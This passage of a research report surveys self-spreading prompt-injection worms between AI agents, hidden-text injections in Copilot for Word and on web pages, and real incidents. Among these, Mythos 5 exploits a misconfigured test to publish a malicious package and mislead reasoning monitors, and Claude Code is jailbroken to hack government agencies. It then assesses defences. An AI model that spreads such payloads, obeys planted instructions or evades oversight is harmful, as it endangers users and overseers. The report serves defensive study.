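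Zhang and colleagues also followed the worm from agent to agent, for up to five hops. Chains lasted an average of 4.8 hops when the worm spread through skills, 4.1 through web links and 3.0 through chat messages. An agent passing on a skill or a link only has to include a pointer to a file that never changes, but it has to write out a chat message again, and small changes build up. For instance, an order from a coordinator might turn into a suggestion from a colleague. These chains apparently ran on Minimax-M2.5, the study's default and most compliant model.

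The study's largest claims come from a calculation. The researchers projected the worm's spread through 40,000 agents that all run the same model, with a fraction γ of the infected agents cleaned in each round of contacts. In their model, the share of agents infected in the long run is

1 − [−ln(1 − γ)] / ln(1 + R)

where R is the number of new infections per infected agent in one round. For Kimi-K2.5, with R at 2.0 and 5% of infections cleaned per round, this gives 1 − 0.051/1.099, or about 95%. If operators cleaned half the infected agents every round, 37% would still be infected.

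Zhang and colleagues projected an outbreak of this size but did not observe one. The projection assumes that every agent has five attentive contacts in each round and that each contact may involve up to three rounds of persuasion. They acknowledge that in a real channel, messages from people and other agents would compete for an agent's attention, and a person might notice a request to change a configuration file. The five-hop chains are better evidence because the researchers observed them directly.

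They also tested two of OpenClaw's own controls. Restricting which shell commands an agent could run stopped every payload, but the worm still got into the configuration file in 75% of trials and spread onward in 70%, so copying and harmful action need separate safeguards. Running all the agent's tools in a sandbox, a sealed environment whose changes disappear at the end of the session, reduced both rates to zero. Neither control was switched on in any of 50 configuration files that operators had posted publicly (36 backups and 14 from active installations), though operators who publish their configurations may not be typical.

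The worm also worked on Hermes Agent, a separately developed program, after the researchers adapted it. With Minimax-M2.5, it succeeded in 57% of 60 trials on Hermes, compared with 91% for the same kind of attack on OpenClaw with the same model. Hermes scans new skills for dangerous commands and doesn't load their full text automatically, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

### Six agents on a shared coding job

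People wrote the AgentWorm text, but a language model can write self-copying instructions too. Papadopoulos and colleagues, at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL, used Kimi K2.5 to write and improve nearly all of theirs. They chose an open model because Claude models refused the task. Kimi was shown how well each version had spread and proposed changes. The best versions went into the next generation. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one payload, which deletes files, after the researchers got past its refusals.

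In the first setting, six agents shared a programming project. One agent's system prompt gave it a belief and the aim of spreading it, and that agent could only send private messages. The other five had ordinary coding tasks, a shared workspace and private memory files. After 30 turns, a language model checked each memory file and counted the agent as infected only if the file contained a clear argument for the belief.

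Harmless beliefs, such as devotion to whales, spread among agents on nearly all the models. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Some of the Gemini agents stopped their coding work and wrote scripts to keep the belief in place. They seldom went further, but in one of 20 trials an agent tried to use a network command to change settings on the machine that hosted it.

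The belief spread much less when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which would then have had to convince the rest. In the ordinary setting, the first agent could keep sending messages to everyone, and most infections came directly from it. The high infection rates in that setting are therefore weak evidence that a belief can travel from agent to agent by itself.

### A chain of agents that forget

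The second setting tested this. Two agents met, exchanged messages for ten turns each, and then lost all memory of the conversation. If the second agent had become infected, it then met new agents. The setup imitated OpenClaw, so each agent had a general memory file and a file called SOUL.md, which went into its system prompt at the start of every session.

For this setting, the researchers developed four payloads that make an agent create a file advertising a cryptocurrency, secretly add a mark to a programmer's saved work, delete files from a user's home folder, or run an installation script from an unknown source. The evolutionary search kept versions that survived two steps, and the researchers then tested those versions over five steps. The infection rates are therefore for carefully selected payloads and would be lower for a typical first draft. A fifth payload, meant to leak secrets,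 never spread on Claude Haiku 4.5 but had some success on Gemini 3 Flash.

Xakep, a Russian security magazine, describes a run in which the deletion payload convinced Claude Haiku 4.5 that a previous user had left a mess on a shared machine. The agent then deleted a folder of credentials, SSH keys and a code project. Haiku had rejected all of the openly harmful beliefs, so a model's resistance to an extreme idea is weak evidence of whether it will carry out a harmful action that looks like routine maintenance.

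The place where an agent saved the payload largely determined whether the chain continued.

| Where the infected agent kept the payload | Share of cases | Next agent infected | Infected agent did not pass it on | Next agent did not accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

An agent with the payload in SOUL.md passed it on 77% of the time, and the next agent accepted it in about 71% of cases. With the payload in another file, the agent passed it on only 32% of the time, and the next agent accepted it in about 55% of cases. Most of the gap therefore comes from whether the agent passes the payload on. An agent that starts without the instruction in its system prompt often overlooks the file or ignores its contents.

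Agents with real work to do were also unlikely to pass the payload on, because they went back to their project files and never mentioned it. Agents with an empty SOUL.md were the easiest to infect. Telling agents they were on a social network made them more suspicious of incoming messages and lowered the infection rate.

More capable models were not always harder to infect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, and even when the researchers put the payload in its SOUL.md, it deleted the text and warned the agent it was talking to. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also highly resistant, though less so with an empty SOUL.md. But GPT-5.4, which had rejected the AI supremacy belief in the coding project, was about as easy to infect in the chain as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The evolutionary search used Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, so the rates for other models also depend on how well the payloads transfer to them.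 A search aimed at GPT-5.4 might have produced a higher rate for that model.

### Copies that change on the way

A message can keep spreading between agents after its original purpose is lost. When the researchers sent beliefs through ten steps, many agents reworded the message, so the next agents read a slightly different version. An argument for American dominance became a note about the type of computer the agents ran on. Infection rates stayed about the same because the agents were still passing something on. Payloads with instructions to copy the text exactly kept their content much better, and the search repeatedly found this solution.

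Kimi, the language model that wrote the payloads, also influenced their style. Many of them mention consciousness, resonance or the survival of memory, even when the payload is about something else. Most of these themes were about as common when the researchers had Kimi write new payloads without any selection, so their frequency is weak evidence that they help a payload spread. Mentions of consciousness or persistence, for example, appeared in 96% of the new payloads and 99% of the successful ones. Removing the themes tended to weaken the harmful beliefs but made little difference to most of the practical payloads. A filter for this style would therefore catch many payloads from this kind of search but miss others that work just as well.

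### Why all four payloads survived 20 steps

In a separate test, the researchers ran the four practical payloads through 20 steps, and all four reached the end. The test did not follow a single line of agents, so this result is compatible with an infection rate of about 55% per step, which would give a single line only a six-in-a-million chance of infection through all 20 steps.

At every step the researchers ran 20 meetings and shared them out among the agents that had become infected at the previous step. Agents that had not become infected dropped out. If ten agents were infected, each met two new ones, and if only two were infected, each met ten. In terms of the spreading model, the number of contacts per infected agent rose whenever infections became rare. A payload would disappear only if all 20 meetings in a step failed. With an independent 55% chance of success per meeting, the probability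 of that is

0.45²⁰ ≈ 0.00000012

and the chance of it happening at any of the 20 steps is only about two in a million. Survival was therefore almost certain at the very rate that would doom a single line. Even at 17%, a payload would have survived all 20 steps about 61% of the time. The survival of the four payloads is no evidence that the rate was higher than 55% or that the steps depended on each other.

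Other results give reasons to doubt a constant rate. The researchers erased everything except SOUL.md between steps, so the payload had to travel in the file that spreads it best. Some agents also changed the payload along the way, either by adding the name of a colleague who had vouched for it or by softening its orders. When the researchers compared versions from the end of the test in 50 new meetings each, some infected more agents than the original had. The chance of infection at a late step can therefore depend on earlier changes to the text, so the steps can't be assumed to be independent. To measure how often a single line of transmission survives, researchers would have to run many unbranched chains and count how many reached the end.

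### The one-paragraph warning

The most effective defence in the study was a paragraph at the end of SOUL.md with a warning that self-spreading ideas existed and an instruction to refuse any request to do something and pass the request on. With this paragraph in place, the practical payloads stopped spreading. Some agents persuaded the infected agent to delete the payload from its file.

The researchers then repeated their search, this time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with the warning. In 15 generations, none of the more than 150 payloads spread beyond one step. This is a stronger test than replaying old payloads, because Kimi could read the failed conversations and write new payloads specifically to get around the warning. But it covers only one search method and one model, and Kimi's payloads had to include an open request for copies, which is what the warning describes.

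Written rules did much less against AgentWorm. Zhang and colleagues took three sets of rules from OpenClaw users and tested them on four models. The strictest set barred agents from changing their own configuration files in response to instructions in a message, web page or skill. It lowered the worm's overall success rate from 65% to 37%, but attacks delivered through skills still succeeded half the time.

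The two studies used different models, so the gap may come partly from how readily those models follow instructions. It may also reflect the rules, since the warning in *Mind Viruses* describes the act of spreading, while the OpenClaw rules describe untrusted sources and protected files. A skill can spread without an obvious request to do so, because the agent only has to recommend a package. Nobody has yet tested the *Mind Viruses* warning against AgentWorm, so the warning's near-perfect record applies only to payloads containing an explicit request to copy them.

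The results in the chain also depend on two agents reading only each other's messages. When Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for agents, they found no payload that could spread to a second agent through ordinary posts. Infected agents mixed the payload with other topics in their posts, and too little of it remained to infect another agent. The researchers had some success with Gemini 3 Flash only when the payload's installation script overwrote SOUL.md directly, so conventional malware did the copying. They also found about 2,000 apparent attempts at such attacks in an archive of real Moltbook posts, but no sustained spread between agents.

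### Copilot for Word

An instruction can also spread between documents when people unknowingly pass it on. In July 2026 Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, demonstrated this with Copilot for Word, Microsoft's writing assistant. He hid instructions in a Word document as tiny white text on a white background. Copilot ignores formatting when it reads a document, so it received the hidden text along with the rest.

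When someone used the document as a source for a financial report, Copilot halved the figures in the new report and copied the hidden instructions into it, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*. Anyone who later drafted from that report could trigger the same changes, even if the original document no longer existed. Users didn't always have to choose the infected file, because Copilot could also find it while searching their cloud storage. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, had often seen hidden white text, but never text designed to copy itself.

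The attack is passed on through the same steps as between agents, with the new document serving as the memory file. Måløy wrote the original instructions, and Copilot, the generative model, reproduced them. The people who shared the reports had no reason to suspect anything, since they couldn't see the hidden text and a halved figure looks like any other number. A reader might catch the error by checking the report against its sources.

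Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft on 6 March, and Microsoft confirmed it on 31 March, according to *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026). Microsoft's first fix, a new version of Copilot's editing feature in early April, blocked Måløy's original wording but not a reworded prompt. Its second fix, on 14 July, moved Copilot for Word to a newer model, GPT-5.5. iTnews reports that Måløy had bypassed this fix by the next day "using GPT-5.6", which could mean either that GPT-5.6 helped to write the new prompt or that it was the model under attack.

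Måløy published his findings on 28 July but withheld the exact wording. The problem was still open 144 days after his first report, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*. He argues that filtering is difficult because a model has to read a text to judge whether it is safe, and by then the text may already have influenced it. That argument applies less to systems that keep untrusted text away from the model that can take actions.

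The failed fixes show that the weakness did not depend on one prompt or one model, but they don't show how fast the instructions would spread in an office. Måløy demonstrated that a copy could infect another document, but the press reports give no success rate per document. The spread also depends on how often people draft new reports from old ones, which is unknown. An infected template used by a whole department could infect many documents even if Copilot followed the instructions only occasionally.

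## What has happened outside the laboratory

Måløy's Copilot worm was a researcher's demonstration, and GPT-Red attacked the vending machine in an authorised test. To judge whether generated adversarial inputs have hurt anyone, we need to know whether, in each public case, a generative model wrote the harmful input, an AI system failed, and real harm followed. None of the cases below has all three confirmed, often because nobody knows who or what wrote the text.

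### Instructions planted on web pages

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections on the public web. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes a monthly snapshot of two to three billion pages, mostly static ones such as blogs and forums. Software picked out pages with well-known injection phrases, Google's Gemini model classified each passage by purpose, and people reviewed what was left. Most hits from a simple search were false alarms, such as research papers and articles about prompt injection.

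The real injections were mostly crude. Many were pranks, such as invisible text telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Others were meant to make assistants add specific content to a summary or recommend the site's owner over competitors. Some tried to keep AI agents away, and one lured them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number tried to steal data, and others tried to make an assistant delete files on the user's computer. Google thought its deletion example was unlikely to work, and it saw few signs of the advanced methods security researchers had published in 2025.

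The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no base count, so the absolute increase is unknown. Its scan recorded only what was on the pages, not how many AI systems read the instructions or obeyed them. It left out most social media and could miss injections with unusual wording. Most of the people who wrote the injections are unknown. Google thought that an automated marketing tool had produced one of the more intricate promotional prompts, but it is unclear whether that tool used a language model.

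The security company Forcepoint published the results of its own search in the same week. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Forcepoint found attempts to defraud agents that can make payments, including a page with complete instructions for a PayPal transaction. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint took the reuse of templates across several sites as a sign of organised tooling.

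### The file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026 Forever Security, a company that monitors AI agents for its customers, reported an injection on a customer's computer. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes a file called AGENTS.md, the name developers give to a project's standing instructions for coding agents. The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but included an instruction to install a malicious package. The customer's agent tried to install the package, but Forever's software stopped the attempt.

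A website can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user clicking anything. Operating systems ask for approval before they run a downloaded program, but they don't treat plain text as a program. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, follows an AGENTS.md file only in trusted folders, and Downloads becomes one once the user has worked there.

In Forever's tests, Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts. Most tests used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once, in an isolated virtual machine. Claude Code was harder to fool, and the researchers wrote a different file for it that presented a settings change as part of a company's internal network. Claude Code made the change about half the time, sending the user's login token to a server the researchers controlled.

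All of this comes from a company that sells protection against such attacks, and the real case involved one machine. Nobody knows how the file got there, though TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the researchers assume a browser picked it up from a compromised website. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that the news site BleepingComputer checked a demonstration of the download with a harmless file. The check supports the claim that a web page can save such a file, but not the 90% success rate or the account of what happened on the customer's machine. It is also unknown whether a person or a language model wrote the original instructions.

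### hackerbot-claw

The best-documented attempt by an apparent AI agent to inject instructions into another came from hackerbot-claw, a GitHub account that attacked public software projects in late February and early March 2026. The account described itself as an autonomous research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. No outside evidence confirms how much it did without human help, and *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) calls it "autonomous or semi-autonomous". A person may have written or chosen some of its messages.

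One target was Datadog, a software-monitoring company that uses Claude to sort incoming reports on a public project. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, is Datadog's own account. On 27 February the attacker posted two reports containing instructions for Claude. One told it to label every open report, and the other to edit the file that lists who is responsible for the code. Claude identified both as attacks and ignored them. The attacker had evidently studied the target, because the text mentioned some of the defensive rules in Claude's instructions.

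In *hackerbot-claw*, Sharma (2026) describes two more attempts, against a project called ambient-code. The attacker replaced the project's standing instructions for Claude Code with instructions to deface a file and post a fake approval. When that failed, it tried again with a version disguised as ordinary review guidelines. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused both times and warned the project's maintainers.

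All four injections failed, and the account's successful attacks exploited ordinary software flaws. Another Datadog project had an automated workflow that inserted file names into a command without checking them. The attacker submitted a file whose name contained a command, and Datadog's system ran it, which let the attacker add a harmless change on a separate branch. The most serious attack was on Trivy, a widely used security scanner. Sharma reports that one of Trivy's workflows ran code submitted by strangers, which let the attacker steal an access token. Whoever used the token then took the project offline, deleted years of releases and published a suspicious version of Trivy's add-on for a code editor.

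That add-on did target AI systems. According to a vulnerability record from GCVE (2026), the malicious version tried to use a developer's own AI coding agent to collect sensitive information and send it out. It ran several AI tools with a prompt instructing them to publish what they found on GitHub, according to GCVE's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026). These records describe what the code was built to do, so they are not evidence that any agent complied. The method differs from the usual prompt injection because the malicious program was already running on the developer's computer and could prompt the agent directly.

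Claude's four refusals say little about how it would fare against many such attempts. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of at least one successful injection against Opus 4.6. If the attempts were independent, the chance p for each one would satisfy

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.217

which gives p ≈ 0.24%. Four attempts would then include a success only about 1% of the time. But more than 10,000 public workflows use the same Claude tool as Datadog, and one attempt on each would produce about 24 successes. The true number could be very different, because the workflows use different models and repeated attempts are seldom independent.

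Better disguises might also have helped the attacker. In a demonstration called Friendly Fire, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, planted instructions in an open-source library and disguised them as part of its routine security tooling. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against* reports that the same attack made four models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, run a malicious program while reviewing the library. Those agents were allowed to approve their own commands, while the reviewer at ambient-code could use only a few harmless ones, so the wording alone doesn't explain the difference in outcome.

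### Incidents with an AI attacker

AI agents were the attackers in two of the most prominent incidents of 2026, but neither is a confirmed case of one AI system making another fail with adversarial input.

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in an evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to SC Media, they used exposed credentials and application flaws, and ran code on 41 of the company's production machines. Exposed credentials work just as well on a system with no AI, so the break-in is evidence of the agents' hacking ability, not of other models' fragility.

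In the second incident, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 a simulated hacking exercise and told it that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The model wrote a malicious package and uploaded it to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

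According to StepSecurity, that system was a scanner that routinely installs Python packages to check them for malware. It is unclear whether the scanner used AI. The hidden code ran as soon as the scanner installed the package, so even a scanner built around a language model could have lost its credentials without the model misclassifying anything.

Anthropic's later investigation of the same incident found a closer example of one model's text misleading another. The company tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and look for sabotage or reckless behaviour. They would have missed this incident because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led them to judge that nobody was at risk. No one had set out to fool the monitors, and the failure caused no harm because it happened in a test after the incident. Anthropic says its separate live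 monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour.

### When an agent trusts the wrong file

In the clearest case of real harm after an AI system's safeguards failed, a person directed the attack. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*, a Finnish report on research by the security company Check Point, describes how one attacker used Claude Code to break into nine Mexican government agencies. Claude refused at first. The attacker then put instructions for penetration testing (authorised hacking to find weaknesses) into the file that Claude Code reads at the start of each session. Claude accepted the instructions in later sessions, and over 34 sessions it ran 5,317 commands in response to 1,088 prompts from the attacker. The attacker jailbroke their own assistant rather than attacking someone else's, and it is unknown whether a model helped write the instructions.

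Malicious instructions written by an outsider may also have caused real harm. According to FixVibeCode's *The Agent Did What You Told It Not To*, the security company Field Effect saw a coding agent download and run a password-stealing program after a developer copied a project containing such instructions. The post is anonymous and second-hand, so the case needs better confirmation.

A malicious file can also exploit an AI tool without fooling the model inside it. ETN describes a since-fixed flaw in Claude Code that let a hidden setting run an attacker's command as soon as the agent opened a project. SC Media reports that two waves of self-spreading malware in May and June 2026, Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma, exploited the configuration files of AI coding assistants. The first wave compromised more than 170 software packages. Its success is weak evidence that any model failed, because some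 of these files can start a program without the model making a decision.

AI agents sometimes go wrong even when nobody wrote their input as an attack. Many websites now publish text files that guide AI agents through their content. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes a study of 8,265 such files at defence contractors and large companies. Of these, 120 pointed to unregistered software packages or web domains. When the researchers registered a few of the names and uploaded packages that reported back to them, the first report arrived within an hour.

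The first response came from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. The language models that wrote the documentation may have invented some of the missing packages. If so, one model's error led other AI systems to install code from strangers. Old names and copying mistakes could also explain the missing packages, and nobody has reported how many come from each cause.

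The table applies the three tests to each case.

| Case | Did a generative model write the input? | Did an AI system fail? | Real harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injections on public web pages | Mostly unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| AGENTS.md in a Downloads folder | Unknown | Yes, according to the vendor | No, blocked |
| hackerbot-claw's four injections | Unknown, the account claimed to be an AI | No, Claude refused | No |
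| Takeover of the Trivy project | Unknown, same account | No, a workflow flaw and a stolen token | Yes |
| Trivy's malicious add-on | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hugging Face break-in | Yes, AI agents attacked | No, credentials and software flaws | Yes |
| Mythos 5's PyPI package | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
| Mythos 5's reasoning and the monitor | Yes | Yes, in a later test | No |
| Break-ins at Mexican agencies | Unknown, a person supplied it | Yes, a jailbreak | Yes |
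| Agent that ran a password stealer | Unknown | Yes, but unconfirmed | Yes, but unconfirmed |
| Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Unregistered packages in website guides | Unknown, possibly in part | Yes | No, a researchers' test |

### Whether attackers need adversarial inputs

In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues questioned how much adversarial examples matter for security, since real attackers usually have simpler means. For example, someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover or remove the sign. Much of the 2026 record supports this view. hackerbot-claw tried both adversarial inputs and ordinary software flaws, and only the software flaws worked. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used credentials and known kinds of flaw. None of the cases in the table relied on an image with optimised pixels.

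The main reply to the sceptics is that many AI systems can now act on what they read. Forcepoint considers an assistant that can only summarise pages a low risk, but one that can run commands or make payments a valuable target. A plain text file may be the simplest way to attack such an agent. The attacker needs no stolen password, and in the Downloads case the file would have avoided the check that stops an unapproved program. The sceptics' argument therefore still applies to elaborate pixel attacks, but much less to prompt injection.

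Google expects injections to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are now more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to automate their work. However, Google's own scan found little sophistication so far.

People may also act on an AI system's wrong answer without checking it, because the answer sounds authoritative. The examples described earlier, a false stop sign on a Tesla's monitor and a dangerous acne drug that models called safe in pregnancy, came from researchers' tests. Similar failures in ordinary use could be hard to trace, because a person who follows bad advice may never learn that it was based on an altered picture. Even conventional break-ins can go unnoticed. When Anthropic contacted the organisations that its models had attacked, neither of the two it reached had detected the activity.

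## Defences for systems that read model output

A defence has to work even when nobody notices the attack. Developers can train a model to resist attacks, clean or screen what it reads, or limit the damage it can do when it is wrong.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training puts a search for attacks inside the ordinary training of a model. In the notation used earlier for pixel attacks, it solves

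minimise over θ: E[ max over d of J(θ, x + d, y) ], subject to |dᵢ| ≤ ε for every element i

The inner part finds the change d that raises the loss most on each image x. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on those altered images. Training alternates between the two, so each new round of attacks targets the updated model. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes variants that add attacks developed on several other models.

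A generator can replace the inner search. If g is a generative model with weights φ, the two sides play

minimise over θ, maximise over φ: E[ J(θ, g(x), y) ]

This also allows training on text or entirely new images, where there is no small change d to calculate. But the model is trained only on the attacks that g tends to produce, and trained attackers often converge on one kind of attack.

Resistance to one source of attacks may not extend to another. Suppose a classifier multiplies two features by 0.5 each, adds the results, and is right if the total is above zero. An input of (1, 1) scores 1. Attack A lowers the first feature by 3, which brings the score to −0.5. Attack B lowers the second feature by 1.5, which brings the score to 0.25, so only A works. Training against A might shift the weights to 0.1 and 0.9. Attack A then leaves a score of 0.7 and fails, but B brings the score to −0.35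 and succeeds because the classifier now relies mostly on the second feature.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found a similar gap in three language models that developers had trained on attacks prepared in advance. Only 2% of the fixed prompt injections in AgentDojo succeeded against one of them, Meta-SecAlign, but 96% succeeded when a language model wrote and revised injections to beat it. A language model trained by reinforcement learning beat the other two, StruQ and Circuit Breakers, every time. Nasr and colleagues conclude that only training with attacks optimised during training has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used there. Repaired judges likewise resisted old strings better than newly discovered ones, and GPT-5.6 resisted GPT-Red better than its smaller versions resisted a newly trained attacker.

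This training can also make a model less useful. *PromptArmor* (2025) leaves methods such as SecAlign out of its comparison because the trained models do poorly on AgentDojo's tasks even without an attack, largely because they have become worse at following instructions. The loss may be avoidable, since OpenAI reports none for GPT-5.6.

### Cleaning the input

In 2022 Weili Nie and colleagues proposed DiffPure, which runs each picture through a diffusion model before a classifier sees it. This is called purification. It first adds random noise n to the picture x:

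x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · n

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the picture remains after noise is added. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. It learned from ordinary pictures, so it should fill in ordinary detail and leave out the attack.

Most of the protection has to come from the denoising, because the noise alone would not be enough. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, an attack moves each one by 0.06, and a is 0.9, the noise at each pixel is more than five times as large as what remains of the attack. But in the linear classifier described at the start of the report, the attack's thousands of aligned changes add up, while random ones mostly cancel. On a small colour picture with 3,072 values, the attack's effect on the classifier's score is still about ten times the typical effect of the noise. Adding more noise removes more of the attack but also more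 of the object, so the classifier makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Denoising each picture also takes many passes through a large network.

Early tests overstated how well purification works. It is random and takes many steps, which makes gradients hard to calculate, and an optimiser with poor gradients can fail even against a weak defence. Later tests, including one by Lee and Kim in 2023, calculated better gradients through the purification steps and averaged them over many random runs. The purified classifiers were much easier to fool than first reported. These attacks all used numerical optimisation. Pictures from a diffusion attack such as *ScoreAdv* may be harder still to purify, because a diffusion model already gives them a high probability and so would remove less from them, though this is an inference from how the two methods work.

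Developers can also clean the text that an agent reads. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, studied planted text that poses as trusted data, such as the name of a comment's author, without giving the agent any instruction. The researchers designed the attacks themselves and tried them on six models from late 2025. On structured records, between 31.3% and 43.3% of the attacks succeeded. Removing punctuation that could imitate the structure of the records cut this to 3.0% or less. It also damaged links and file paths in legitimate text, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell from at least 81% to between 68% and 72%.

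Adding a secret random code to the name of each field worked about as well on these records and lowered accuracy by at most seven percentage points. On web pages, where the code replaced the number of each button, it stopped every attack unless the attacker guessed the code. When the attacker guessed correctly, 60% to 100% of attacks succeeded.

### Running a small model first

Transfer usually helps attackers, but Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, use it to catch jailbreaks. Their safeguard gives each prompt to a very small "draft" model, with about 125 to 135 million parameters, before the large model sees it. The draft model writes 20 answers, and a guard model labels each one safe or unsafe. The system blocks the prompt if

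(unsafe answers) / 20 > 0.15

which means at least four of the 20. The quality of the answers doesn't matter, because no user sees them. They give the guard something more revealing to judge than the prompt alone.

The safeguard let through 32.4% fewer jailbreaks on average than the same guard reading only the prompt. It took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds to catch an attack, while a guard that waited for the large model's answer took more than 334 seconds in the slowest case. It passed 98% of harmless prompts, the same as the ordinary guard. The test used large models from 2024.

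The average combines a 57% reduction for GCG, a numerical optimiser, with a reduction of only 7.74% for AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm. GCG's prompts often worked on the draft models too, with transfer rates of up to 88%, while most of AutoDAN's rates were below 20%. Lower transfer makes the system less likely to block a prompt. If the guard labels all 20 answers correctly, the system blocks the prompt 99.9% of the time when each answer has an independent 50% chance of being unsafe, but only 13% of the time when that chance is 10%.

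The safeguard therefore fails when a jailbreak depends on something specific to the large model. It could also fail when the small model is too weak to understand a disguised request. It can also miss prompt injections, because the planted text may ask for something that looks harmless in writing, such as forwarding an email. Using the draft model improved on a guard that reads the large model's real answer by 17.38% on average, but the standard deviation was 44.65%, so it almost certainly did worse in some combinations of model and attack.

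An attacker who knows about the safeguard would look for prompts that work on the large model and fail on the small one. Cai and colleagues write this goal as

minimise: −log p_target(harmful answer) + λ · log p_draft(harmful answer)

They argue that the attack is hard to carry out because the two models split text into different tokens, but they do not report running it. The argument applies mainly to optimisers that need gradients from both models. A language model that writes ordinary sentences can test each one on both models even though they split text differently.

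### Pages written to win citations

AI search engines choose a few web pages, give them to a language model and show the user an answer with citations. Site owners can use AI tools to rewrite a page so that the engine is more likely to use it. The rewritten page may contain no false statements or planted instructions, so ordinary filters have little to detect.

Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, present a defence called GEO Defender. Its first part adjusts the reranker, the model that chooses which pages the answering model reads. For each page d it compares the new ranking probability with the old one:

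r(d) = log( π_new(d) / π_old(d) )

If a page's probability falls from 0.20 to 0.05, r is log 0.25, or about −1.39. Training makes r lower for rewritten pages than for honest ones. In the second part, a language model compares answers where the answering model resisted manipulation with answers where it did not, and writes lessons about when to trust a source. The answering model reads these lessons, called an "experience library", with every query. Its weights stay the same, so an operator can use the library with a different model.

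GEO Defender learned from 36 examples of three rewriting methods. In 616 tests with seven methods, it lowered the share of answers that relied on the rewritten page from 50.32% to 6.20%, averaged over five models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. When libraries built with one model were used on another, the share was 4.06% to 9.09%. A fixed warning to scrutinise sources lowered the share only to 46.98%, and it made GPT-5.5 use far fewer honest pages. With GEO Defender, the models used honest pages 94.12% as much as they did when no page had been tampered with.

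The defence may mainly harm honest publishers. Each rewritten page kept the facts of its original, and Li and colleagues accept that intent separates optimisation from manipulation. A hospital that used the same tools to make accurate advice easier to find could lose its place in the answer. The figure for honest pages does not measure this risk, because it covers only pages that nobody had rewritten. The seven methods also existed before the defence, so the results do not show how well it would work against a tool trained to get past it.

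### Keeping instructions apart from data

Training, cleaning and screening are all meant to keep the model from being misled. Debenedetti and colleagues assumed that some attacks would succeed, and designed CaMeL (2025) to limit their effects.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send the latest meeting notes to Bob. A planning model reads only this request and writes a short program that finds the notes, looks up Bob's address and sends the email. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted documents. It can't call any tools and can only fill in values the program needs, such as the address. Ordinary software runs the program. If the notes contain an instruction to delete the user's files, it may mislead the quarantined model, but the program has no step that deletes anything.

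The planted text could still supply a false address for Bob. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its origin and checks the label before a sensitive action, so it can refuse to send private notes to an address that came from an untrusted document.

Choi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to test this design on 96 ordinary tasks and 108 of their data injections. Without the labels, 25.0% of the attacks succeeded. The standard version, which uses labels, did little better at 23.1%, because a bug removed the labels when the quarantined model extracted a value. A strict version stopped every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

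| Defence | Data injections that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the model's own training | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes in field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which restricts tool use by written policy | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict | 0% | 36.5% |

The agent completed about 35 of the 96 tasks in the strict version, compared with 83 without it. A bank might accept that completion rate for payments, but few people would keep an assistant that failed at most of its tasks.

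Separation leaves the quarantined model as fragile as before, since it still misread 25.0% of the attacks badly enough for them to work. The design reduces harm by removing the tools and permissions that would turn a misreading into a catastrophic output.

### When the agent misreads the screen

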